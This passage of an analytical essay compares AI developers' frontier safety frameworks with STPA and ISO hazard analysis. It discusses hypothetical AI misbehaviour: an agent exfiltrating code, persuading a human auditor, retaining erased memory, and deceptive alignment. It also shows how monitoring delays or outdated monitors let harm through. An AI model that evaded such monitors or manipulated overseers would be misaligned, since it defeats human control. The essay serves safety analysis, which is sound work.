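The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report, which surveys its members' practice, describes two approaches. Analysts may start with a potentially catastrophic situation, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might make it possible. Or they may start with a model's capabilities and project how people could misuse them or how they might cause accidental harm. The Forum recommends combining the two. To explore how capabilities could lead to harm, developers use expert surveys, forecasting studies, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

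The Forum also lists four features of risks that belong in a safety framework: the model adds to the danger, the harm is severe and widespread, a credible path leads to the harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. These features closely match Meta's filters, and the main difference is over plausibility. The Forum asks for a credible path, even if the harm is unlikely, while Meta also requires a scenario that its analysts can simulate.

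Google DeepMind comes closest to Meta's order of reasoning. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0, as METR quoted it in December 2025, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. Each path ends in harm, but DeepMind defines that harm by a general standard of severity, while Meta lists particular outcomes.

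OpenAI starts from a risk domain. Its Preparedness Framework, Version 2, lists three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, staff model the severe harms that advanced capabilities could cause and set thresholds to match, and an internal safety group approves the result. A "high" threshold marks a significant increase in an existing danger, and a "critical" threshold marks a new kind of danger.

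Anthropic starts with capabilities and attaches harms to them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems whose access and autonomy are great enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI systems that can automate research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security.

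The fuller threat models are in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose which threat models to assess, specify them, and analyze the danger that remains after safeguards. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes the threat first, then the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the overall risk. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lays out a threat model with specific pathways and supports its conclusion with eight claims. One of these is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which makes the quality of the threat modeling an explicit part of the safety argument.

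| Framework | Analysts start from | Where the harm comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Version 2 | Catastrophic outcomes, or failed control mechanisms for loss of control | At the start |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 | Paths to severe harm | At the end of each path |
| OpenAI, Version 2 | Risk domains | In a threat model for each domain |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | Capability thresholds | In the wording of each threshold |

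A developer that starts from a capability may set a threshold before working out which threat it addresses. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. According to the change log in Anthropic's current policy, the company wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In 2024 it concluded that the level of capability it had chosen did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it demoted the threshold to a checkpoint for further testing.

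However, developers do not always present their reasoning in the order they did it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. In the revised policy, it identifies a shortage of experts as the main obstacle to making such a weapon, since perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the necessary skill. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of these experts to make a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The analysts evidently started with a catastrophe, asked what prevents it today, and defined the capability as whatever would remove that obstacle.

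The threshold for automated research is much less closely tied to any particular harm. Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. A company crosses it if AI can replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so systems that normally improve ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

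Anthropic has already had to apply this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Testing one model therefore could not have settled whether the company had met the threshold.

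Every developer also needs a baseline for judging what a model adds. Meta compares its scenarios with a world without general-purpose AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its threshold on helping novices make known weapons, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new weapons. Developers could instead compare each model with what is already on the market, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that this allows "risk creep". If five successive models each made an attack 10 percent more likely than the one before, none would look alarming beside its predecessor, but together they would make the attack 61 percent more likely. A fixed baseline would reveal that increase, though the Forum says it could also hold back a careful developer whose competitors took fewer precautions.

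### Why developers work this way

Developers start from catastrophes mainly to set priorities. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a nuclear plant has one clearly defined use, while a general-purpose model has very many. Testers cannot examine every ability with the same care, but they can use a short list of outcomes to decide which abilities deserve months of expert time. The Forum adds that ranking risks by severity and scale lets an organization divide its resources in proportion. It mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as a benchmark for severity, and it notes that the British government's risk register classifies an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.

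This is a strong argument for testing some abilities before others, but a weaker one for leaving a harm off the list. Meta acknowledges that harms that fail its filters can still be serious, and two of the filters, plausibility and novelty, don't measure how many people would suffer.

Meta also argues that outcomes stay relevant longer than capabilities, because models change every few months but a mass poisoning will be just as bad in ten years. Its own revisions give this some support. The three chemical and biological outcomes that METR quoted from Meta's first framework are almost unchanged in the second, although Meta rewrote several of the scenarios under them. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its capability thresholds in April, May and July of 2026. The contrast with Anthropic isn't entirely fair, because a precise threshold needs correcting more often than a broad outcome does. For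 example, Anthropic's attempt to define a doubling of AI progress could turn out to be wrong in ways that "proliferation" could not.

Thresholds also let developers prepare for dangers that do not yet exist. Each threshold ties safeguards to a capability in advance, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an "if-then" structure, so developers can avoid paying for protection years too early or rushing to build it too late. They cannot wait to learn from accidents, as older industries often did, because the first accident might be irreversible. They also lack failure records, like those for valves and pumps, from which to calculate probabilities. They rely instead on threat modeling and expert judgment, though the Forum concedes that the evidence for many paths to harm is limited.

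### How outside evaluators scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

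Risk identification covers the reasoning from harms to capabilities. It includes classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and risk modeling, or working out how a risk turns into harm. The median score was 16 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 47 percent, so the weakness was widespread.

Most companies in the SaferAI study scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance. This focus sets priorities but seems to have discouraged a wider search. Ziosi and colleagues similarly judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Every company in the SaferAI study also scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate,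 often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

The scores predate the 2026 versions of Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks. The researchers also caution that scoring involves judgment, and that they measured whether a document contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A developer that does careful threat modeling in private would therefore get little credit for it. This limitation matters for Meta, whose current framework still omits the detailed steps of each path. Readers of its network-attack scenario can learn that phishing and network mapping matter, but not which step of the attack would fail without them.

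## Whether a dangerous capability counts as a hazard

After naming the harms, an STPA team lists hazards, while Meta's analysts write threat scenarios and list the capabilities these require. If a dangerous capability is itself a hazard, developers who do catastrophic threat modeling have in effect completed STPA's first step. Otherwise, they have gone from harms to capabilities without identifying the hazards in between.

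### How STPA gets from losses to hazards

In Leveson and Thomas's method, analysts first identify everyone with a stake in the system, such as its users, operators and customers. They ask what each group values and turn each value into a loss. Passengers value their lives, so loss of life counts as a loss. A power company wants to generate electricity, so loss of power generation counts too. Managers or regulators may add other losses, and the stakeholders can rank them. A loss need not involve injury. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book on the theory behind STPA, lists losses for a mission to the outer planets. One is that scientists on a later mission find microbes from Earth on a distant moon and mistake them for native life.

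Analysts should state a loss without mentioning a cause, such as brake failure or human error. If the stakeholders deliberately exclude some losses, the analysts record the exclusion. Meta's published filters are such a record, since they keep gradual and repairable harms off its main list.

The analysts must also decide where the system ends. Leveson calls this choice arbitrary but important, and recommends drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the release is the hazard, as at the chlorine plant, and the wind and the nearby city belong to the environment because the engineers have little or no control over them. A government that could decide where to build the plant, or who may live near it, would draw a larger boundary and have more hazards to deal with.

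A hazard in STPA has three parts: the system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses. Leveson and Thomas write the plant's hazard as "Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials" and add codes for four losses: injury or death, failure of the plant's mission, environmental damage and loss of power generation. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, each general enough to cover every possible cause. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in the description, because "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't specify what engineers must prevent.

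Analysts turn a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it. If the hazard is that a plant releases dangerous materials, the constraint is that the plant must not release them. Analysts can add another constraint in case the hazard still occurs. For example, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas would not yet write "install a collision avoidance system", because choosing a solution this early could lead analysts to overlook a better one. In a large system, analysts may also divide a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. Keeping an aircraft from getting too close to objects on the ground requires control of its braking, acceleration and steering, and each of these has its own sub-hazards.

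### Testing a capability against the three criteria

Leveson and Thomas set three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state or condition of the system, rather than a fault in one component or a feature of the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be something to prevent. A statement such as "the model can help someone build a weapon" is a good test case because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all base thresholds on similar statements.

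If the system is a company's whole AI service, the model is only one component, alongside the filters, the account checks and the staff who watch for abuse. The danger posed by the model's abilities depends on those other components. Leveson makes the same point with an automatic door. In a building, the door should open whenever someone asks, in case of fire, but on a train it should stay shut while the train is moving. Engineers could not discover both requirements by studying the door alone. Similarly, a model gets the same score on a virology test whether the company plans to offer it to one vaccine laboratory or to anonymous members of the public.

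A developer could reply that the model is the system. Analysts can draw the boundary there, and Leveson lists hazards for a single piece of equipment, the TCAS device that warns pilots of a possible collision. But those hazards are things the device might do, such as contribute to a near miss or cause a pilot to lose control, rather than capabilities it has. The narrow boundary makes most sense when a company publishes a model's weights. The company then loses control over filters, accounts and monitoring, so the model's capabilities are nearly all it can still influence. A dangerous capability is then close to being a condition of the whole system.

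A dangerous capability does not meet the second criterion while the model is on a locked server and answers nobody. The criterion looks easier to meet because an analyst can assume the worst about the environment, such as a patient attacker with money, materials and nobody watching. But access to a hosted model is inside the system boundary, so the analyst cannot assume that the attacker has it. The attacker cannot use the model until the company makes it available or fails to keep thieves out. Chlorine in a sound tank is similar, because it harms nobody whatever the wind direction.

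The third criterion is that a hazard should be a state the system never needs to enter. Leveson and Thomas give "aircraft in flight" as an example that fails. An aircraft in the air can crash, but an airline has to fly. Leveson adds that the rule is also practical, because the designers of an air traffic control system cannot keep planes on the ground but can do a great deal to keep them apart.

People want many of the capabilities in threat models, just as they want aircraft to fly. The skills Meta lists for its weapons scenarios are ones that many customers want in a chemistry tutor, and developers are working hard to build models that can automate research.

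A narrower ability may meet the third criterion. Few customers need a model that can troubleshoot the production of a nerve agent, and a developer can try to keep a model from learning how. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that filtering the training data can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Whether a capability meets the criterion therefore depends on how narrowly the analysts describe it. But a narrow ability can't always be separated from general knowledge, because a model with enough general chemistry might work out the missing details.

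Developers' policies suggest that they see dangerous capabilities as states to manage rather than prevent. When a model crosses a threshold, they usually plan to add safeguards and continue. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, plan for two aircraft coming too close only so that they can separate them as fast as possible. For a developer, a dangerous capability is more like an aircraft's fuel, which the aircraft needs and the crew must handle with care.

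Meta's loss-of-control outcomes largely meet the three criteria for an STPA hazard. A company's inability to monitor its models is a condition of the whole system, and nobody needs it to run a useful service. Only the second criterion is in doubt, because a loss would also require the model to misbehave, and the model is inside the system boundary.

### Rewriting the capability as a hazard

To restate the capability as a hazard, an analyst would name the service and describe what it must never do, such as give a malicious user weapons help that the user could not get elsewhere.

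| | Nuclear plant | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| System | The power plant | The company's AI service |
| Unsafe condition | Releases dangerous materials | Gives a malicious user help with a weapon that they could not get elsewhere |
| Losses | Life, mission, environment, power generation | Life |
| Constraint | The plant must not release dangerous materials | The service must not give a malicious user such help |
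| If the hazard occurs anyway | The operators must detect the release and limit the harm | The company must detect the help and act to prevent an attack |

The malicious user is outside the system, as a mountain is in aviation. In STPA, the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, because the designers can do something about the aircraft. Leveson notes that people in aviation often call the mountain itself a hazard when it is in an aircraft's path.

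The new wording gives engineers more ways to comply. If they invert the capability, they get "the model must not be able to help build a weapon", which they can meet only by removing the ability or giving up the model. Filters, identity checks, account bans and human monitors can all help enforce the constraint they get by inverting the hazard, and legitimate researchers keep the ability they need. The hazard also covers dangers that a capability threshold would miss. For example, a model with no special skill in biology could still fetch a restricted laboratory protocol from a database the company had connected it to.

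However, the wording has two weak points. One is the word "malicious", since a company cannot see what its users intend. Air traffic rules avoid a similar difficulty by setting a minimum distance between aircraft, which controllers can measure. An AI company could similarly define the hazard as the service giving detailed weapons-related help to anyone whose identity and purpose the company has not checked. This would inconvenience some honest users, just as keeping aircraft well apart limits how many can land in an hour.

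The other weak point is "could not get elsewhere", which comes from threat modeling and resembles Meta's requirement that an outcome be new. Whether the help is available elsewhere depends on rival companies and public libraries, so the answer could change suddenly even if the service stayed the same. In a worst-case environment the user has no other source, so a strict STPA analyst would delete the phrase. A leaking plant is no less hazardous because another plant upwind is also leaking. But without a limit like this, the service would enter a hazardous state whenever it repeated a fact from a school chemistry book, and preventing that would make the service useless to students. The phrase may break the rule about the environment, but it helps the hazard satisfy the third criterion.

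### The case for calling a capability a hazard

Dangerous capabilities fit much more easily under the broader ISO definition of a hazard, which is any potential source of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, counts injury to people and damage to property or the environment as harm, so a model that can help build a weapon is clearly a hazard.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) strengthens the case, because a note to its definition says that a hazard may be "permanently present during the intended use of the machine". Its examples include moving parts, noise and the electric arc during welding. An arc welder can't work without the arc, so a hazard in the ISO sense can be something the system needs. This answers the "aircraft in flight" objection. ISO/IEC's guide also states that all products and systems include hazards, and treats safety as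 reducing the risk to a tolerable level.

Other parts of the ISO vocabulary also fit what AI developers do. ISO distinguishes a relevant hazard, which is present at a machine or associated with it, from a significant hazard, which requires the designer to take specific action. A capability threshold similarly separates abilities that call for specific action from those that don't. ISO/IEC also ranks safeguards, with inherently safe design first, guards second and information for the user third. The AI equivalents might be filtering the training data, blocking dangerous answers and publishing a usage policy. Safeguards are ranked this way because built-in protection tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions.

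Ziosi and colleagues compare data filtering to this kind of inherently safe design, but they caution that some changes to a model are less permanent than others. Developers can use "unlearning" methods to suppress an ability after training, and these work in most situations. But attackers can often restore the ability with clever prompts or a little more training, so an unlearned capability may still be a hazard in the ISO sense, though a guarded one.

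Deliberate attacks fit hazard analysis less well. ISO/IEC tells designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behavior. The users it mentions are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, which suggests a focus mainly on accidents. Still, the definition does not exclude malice, and some people will predictably try to misuse a powerful model.

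A developer who calls a capability a hazard is therefore using the word correctly in the ISO sense, but that sense is very broad. Leveson objects to such definitions because almost every state of every system has the potential to do harm. Even the ability to write fluent English is a hazard under the ISO definition, since phishing depends on it. The broad definition is workable in an ISO risk assessment because identifying hazards is only an early step. The assessors must then estimate how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A developer who has found a dangerous capability, like an assessor who has noted that a saw has a blade, still has to make these estimates.

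### Hazardous events and the severity floor

Feakins and colleagues liken threat models to ISO's hazardous events. The comparison fits Meta's threat scenarios, since an attack on a company's network is an event. But the sample safety argument by Feakins and colleagues has two "hazardous events", and neither is really an event. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The other is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

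Leveson thinks it makes no difference whether analysts describe hazards as events ("release of chemicals") or conditions ("chemicals in the atmosphere"), provided they are consistent. A capability comes before either, and corresponds to chemicals still in the tank. Feakins and colleagues probably meant their labels as shorthand, because their argument covers controls from development to monitoring after release. Even so, specialists in safety assurance have labelled a capability as the hazard, when the hazard should be the event it makes possible.

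Feakins and colleagues are more concerned about how much harm a danger must cause to be counted. They cite an influential framework for AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues, which focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They also consider goal misspecification, a well-established hazard in which an AI system pursues a different objective from the one its designers wanted. For example, a company might reward a customer-service agent for closing complaints, and the agent might learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

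The severity floor makes it hard to say when such a fault becomes a hazardous event. It might become one when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides and point out that a floor also excludes lesser harms from misaligned systems, such as psychological harm a flattering chatbot might cause.

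STPA analysts can avoid part of this problem because they assign severity to losses, not hazards. Leveson gives the example of a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The analysis lists losses ranging from the most serious, such as the death of the crew, to the least serious, such as damage to the robot itself. Under a policy similar to NASA's, the designers must eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure people or damage the shuttle, but need only make a reasonable effort with hazards to the robot or other objects in the work area.

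One hazard can also lead to losses of different severity. An unexpected movement of the robot's arm might bruise a technician or kill one. In an STPA of an AI company, goal misspecification would be a possible cause of a hazard such as "AI agents take actions that their operators have not authorized". That hazard could lead to a deleted file or to a hospital losing power, and the analysts could start working on it before anything as serious as the power loss had happened. They could also learn from cases in which the hazard occurred but, by luck, caused no loss.

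However, STPA does not settle who should choose the losses. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice to the stakeholders, and a company that consults only its own managers could list catastrophes alone. It would have to record what it excluded, so outsiders with access to the analysis could object, but following the method would not restore the missing losses.

### What the proxy leaves out

The April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. A threshold mainly captures the possibility of harm. It often leaves out external factors, such as which attackers are active, that affect how an attack would unfold and how likely it is. Test results have the same limitation, since they show what a model can do but cannot express a risk by themselves.

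Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use a model to attempt a mass killing. If a company offers the model to 100 million people, it can expect about ten such users. If it offers the model to only 1,000 researchers, it can expect 0.0001, even before it vets them. The expected number of would-be attackers differs by a factor of 100,000, although the model and its test scores are identical.

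Ziosi and colleagues follow the ISO usage, in which a hazard is a kind of risk source with an inherent property or condition that can cause harm, such as high voltage. Other risk sources, such as confusion over who has the authority to make a decision, are not inherently harmful. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, the tools and access that people give it), as well as other sources of risk such as its context of use. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and, to a lesser extent, tendencies, and treat affordances and context of use less systematically. Affordances matter because the same model poses a different danger if it can order chemicals and run laboratory equipment than if it can only answer questions.

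They also raise a practical problem: developers find it harder to justify a safeguard, or to decide how strong it should be, without tying it to a concrete way that harm could occur. Meta's cutoffs for how often a model must refuse dangerous requests have this problem.

One advantage of the proxy is that a developer can measure a capability before release, when there are no attackers to count. The proxy is also much more reliable when a model lacks an enabling capability than when it has one. Without the capability, the scenario fails however badly the company runs its service. Once the model has it, the test result is little guide to the size of the risk, which also depends on the filters, the users and the staff. Thresholds are therefore more useful for clearing weak models than for showing how to make strong ones safe.

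### Threat models as raw material for an STPA

Mylius would take an STPA's hazards from threat modeling and use threat scenarios to define the analysis's scope and purpose. Analysts would use capability thresholds later, when they look for unsafe control actions.

STPA teams need this kind of help. *Engineering a Safer World* concedes that "no tools exist for identifying hazards" and that the work takes expert knowledge and subjective judgment. STPA provides rules for writing a hazard well and steps for analyzing it, but no procedure for coming up with one. An STPA team is therefore in much the same position as the people in Meta's workshops. When a developer spends months with biologists and security experts working out how an attack might happen, it gathers knowledge that safety engineers would otherwise have to collect themselves.

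The analysts would still have to translate a threat scenario into a hazard, because a scenario includes the attacker's skills and methods, which STPA leaves until its fourth step, and often assigns the danger to the model alone. Mylius's demonstration starts from a threat model with 18 hazards. The four printed in the paper all name the AI agent, although Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components. One of the four hazards is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. If the analysts wrote instead that sensitive data leaves the company without authorization, they would also cover leaks by a careless employee or by an intruder using the agent's account.

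Mylius also argues that when threat modeling has already found hazards of particular concern, safety work should focus on preventing those rather than attempt full coverage. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the STPA will then omit whatever the threat modelers left out. If they considered only weapons, the STPA team's list would contain no loss that would lead it to consider, say, a coding agent bringing down a payment network.

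Leveson and Thomas also expect analysts to revise their list of hazards as later steps turn up new ones, and Mylius proposes using the loss scenarios from an STPA to update the threat models and identify new risk domains. The team might then discover the payment network after all, but only if the same controls happened to be involved in the dangers it had set out to study.

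## What a model of the control structure adds

After listing its hazards, an STPA team draws the control structure and searches it for ways that control could fail. Meta's procedure has no such step. Its analysts go straight from threat scenarios to the capabilities of a single component, the model. If catastrophic threat modeling misses dangers that a full hazard analysis would find, many of them are probably visible only in a control structure.

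### How STPA searches a control structure

A control structure consists of feedback loops in which a controller sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. Leveson and Thomas draw commands as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up, so a higher position on the diagram means more authority. For example, an airliner's crew controls the autopilot, and air traffic controllers control the crew.

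An arrow shows only that one party can send commands to another. Pilots can disregard an instruction, sometimes for good reason, so the analysts have to work out what happens if they do. The diagram also leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are, so it would not show how a fire might spread.

Each controller has a process model, which is its information or beliefs about what it controls, and a way of choosing its commands. A wrong process model can cause an accident even when all the equipment works. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind at Moscow that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers that slow a plane after landing would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up instead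 and hit a highway embankment.

Analysts decide what feedback a controller needs by asking what information its job requires. For example, a computer that has to pulse an aircraft's brakes in a skid must detect the skid, which it can do from wheel speed. Analysts can sometimes find a flaw from the drawing alone, such as a controller that must make a decision but receives no information to base it on.

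In STPA's third step, analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard if it is missing, given when it should not be, mistimed, or of the wrong duration. They also have to state the context, because "the computer applies the brakes" is dangerous during takeoff but essential after landing. At this stage they ignore safeguards. The computer's failure to brake still counts as unsafe when there is a backup braking system, since the backup might fail too. They then turn each unsafe control action into a rule for the controller, such as "the computer must not apply the brakes during a normal takeoff".

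In the fourth step, analysts work backward from each unsafe control action to the reasons a controller might take it. They also look for reasons a sound command might not take effect. Suppose the braking computer fails to brake after landing. One possible reason is that the anti-skid system briefly stops a wheel, the sensor correctly reports a speed of zero, and the computer treats the aircraft as parked. The same accident could still happen if engineers replaced every part in that loop with a new one, because no part had failed.

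### The AI-assisted blackout as a control problem

The fault tree for the blackout began with attackers who wanted an AI model's help to cut off a region's power. An STPA of the company that hosts the model would start from the same loss. The hazard might be that the service helps a user attack a power grid. The company must prevent this or, if it happens anyway, detect it and stop the help before the user has enough to carry out the attack.

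A simple control structure for a hosted model has an enforcement team at the top, which can suspend or restore users' accounts. The model is below the team and answers or refuses each request, and the users are at the bottom. A monitoring system reads the conversations and sends alerts to the team. The team gets most of its information about the users from these alerts.

The command to suspend an account can be unsafe in all four ways:

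| Fault in the command | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team does not suspend an account whose user is getting help with an attack on a grid |
| Given when it should not be | The team suspends a grid operator's account while its engineers are using the model to stop an attack |
| Mistimed | The team suspends the account after the user already has the help the attack requires |
| Wrong duration | The team lifts the suspension while the user is still planning the attack |

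Locking out the grid operator is bad, but it does not lead to the hazard the analysts started with. Leveson and Thomas treat a mismatch like this as a sign that a hazard may be missing from the list. Here the analysts might add the hazard that the service becomes unavailable to people defending a grid. Without it on the list, the safest-looking policy would be to suspend accounts at the slightest suspicion.

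The mistimed suspension can occur without anything breaking. Suppose each of the attackers' requests looks like ordinary security work, which the company wants its model to do, and only the sequence reveals their purpose. The monitoring system flags the conversation within a minute. The alert goes into a queue, which reviewers work through in order of arrival, as instructed.

The reviewers can check 500 alerts a day. That was plenty until the company released a new model and the number of alerts rose to 600 a day. The backlog now grows by 100 alerts a day and reaches 3,000 after 30 days. A new alert then waits 3,000 ÷ 500 = 6 days. If the attackers need the model for three days, the suspension comes three days too late. (These numbers are invented.)

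The monitoring system raised the right alert, the reviewers judged it correctly, and the suspension took effect immediately. The company's managers could have hired more reviewers, but their monthly report covers only the reviewers' accuracy, which is excellent. Nobody tells the managers how long alerts wait. In the control structure, this is a missing feedback arrow, and analysts would have a good chance of noticing it when they asked what a person who sets staffing levels needs to know.

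The company could add waiting times to the report or have reviewers take the most serious alerts first. It could also let the monitoring system pause an account until a person reviews it. But a pause is a new command, so the analysts would have to ask the same questions about it. A false alarm could lock out the grid operator during an attack.

In the fault tree, the nearest box was "They defeat the safeguards on the hosted model", with a probability of 0.1, but the attackers in the queue scenario don't defeat anything. An analyst who estimated that figure by asking testers to trick the model would have missed the queue. The real probability would also change from week to week as the queue grew or shrank, even if the model and the attackers stayed the same. An analyst can easily add a late suspension to the tree once somebody has thought of it. Analysts using STPA are more likely to think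 of it because they have to ask about the timing of every command.

The fault tree covered things that this control structure leaves out. A thief who runs the model from stolen weights has no account to suspend, so the analysts would need to add the security staff and the systems that protect the weights. The control structure also omits the grid's own protection, which is outside the company. STPA doesn't give probabilities, so it would show that a long queue can defeat the safeguard but not how often it will.

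STPA also can't supply the three-day deadline. Analysts can see that a suspension must arrive before the attackers have what they need, but someone who understands attacks on power grids has to tell them whether that takes an hour or a month. Analysts also need to know whether the model can help with such an attack at all, since the queue is harmless if it can't. They use catastrophic threat modeling to answer both questions.

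### An STPA of an agent inside an AI company

Mylius applied all four steps to an imaginary AI company whose researchers use an AI agent to write code and run experiments. The agent can read the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The threat is that the agent might try to send secret code out of the company. Both the scenario and the threat come from a published sketch of a safety case.

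Mylius treated the whole company as the system and the internet as outside it. He listed 14 entities, including the agent, the researcher who uses it, two automated monitors and a human auditor. The analysis covers only the period after deployment. Mylius selected one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He then chose four unsafe control actions as a cross-section and worked out a loss scenario for each.

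In one scenario, the security staff detect the agent's attempt to send out code but delay shutting it down because the company wants urgent research finished. Mylius traces the delay to several causes, including the staff's lack of authority to overrule the research leaders and their mistaken belief that closer monitoring will be enough. Neither better detection nor tests of the agent's abilities would help, because the staff have already detected the attempt and the weakness is in how the company assigns authority.

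The other scenarios involve a software bug that leaves the agent's memory only partly erased, a human auditor whom the agent persuades to approve suspicious work, and an agent that keeps information the company meant it to lose. Engineers would look for that kind of bug with any method. The persuaded auditor better shows what a model of the control structure adds, because that scenario requires both that the auditor can be persuaded and that the company has left the agent a channel for doing so.

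Mylius lists the incomplete memory reset as an unsafe control action. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules it belongs in the fourth step, because the command is sound but does not take effect. The mistake makes little difference here because the analysis still finds the bug, but it shows that the steps are less mechanical than they look.

The study shows that the method can be applied to an AI company and produces plausible scenarios. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than developers already do, because Mylius compared the results with the safety case sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analyzed the same company without STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might identify the same causes.

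### Gaps in the public record

Carlucci and colleagues built their generic developer from public documents, including safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. They began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a description. Analysts turn the description into control loops and note whatever is missing from each loop.

The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 rows, each of which records a controller, a command, the process it acts on and the feedback. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four commands had no named person or team to carry them out:

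- keeping the rules on the AI's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarizing it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to learn who is responsible for them. The documents also name an executive who may authorize temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they don't name anyone who may cut back its use.

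Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have assigned these duties internally without saying so publicly. The developer they model is also a composite, so some of the mismatches could come from combining several companies' documents. The findings are best read as questions for a real developer, which an employee with the right access could probably answer in a few days.

For the STPA itself, they used a much smaller control structure with three controllers: the staff who oversee safety and security, a software engineer, and the AI coding agent. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked. They found the scenarios far too detailed for such a simple system, so they had a second copy of the language model group them into 35 general types.

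One unsafe control action closely resembles the late suspension in the blackout example. The oversight staff stop the AI only after it has produced harmful outputs, either because the company's approval procedure takes too long or because the warning reaches them late. This may be a realistic concern. In the public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

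The researchers also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for accidents that can arise from normal variation in people's work even when every control operates as designed. They found four ways this could happen. In one, the company switches to a new model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. In another, reviewers read the AI's explanation of its code before the code itself, and then check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

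FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an AI system that deliberately evades its monitors. It also works best when analysts can observe how people do their jobs, but Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published accounts. They did not confirm that any of their hazards or patterns occurs in practice, and they did not rank them because they had no data on frequency or severity.

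### Whose losses the analysts counted

Both studies list only losses to the developer. Mylius's six losses include stolen intellectual property, lower research productivity and damage to the company's reputation. Carlucci and colleagues also list six, but concentrate on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Neither list includes mass casualties, where catastrophic threat modeling starts. A reader might conclude that STPA only works for harms to the company itself.

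Carlucci and colleagues argue for this restriction. They treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder that the developer's outputs affect. If a model's weights leak, the developer loses intellectual property and society faces uncontrolled proliferation. They worry that combining the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

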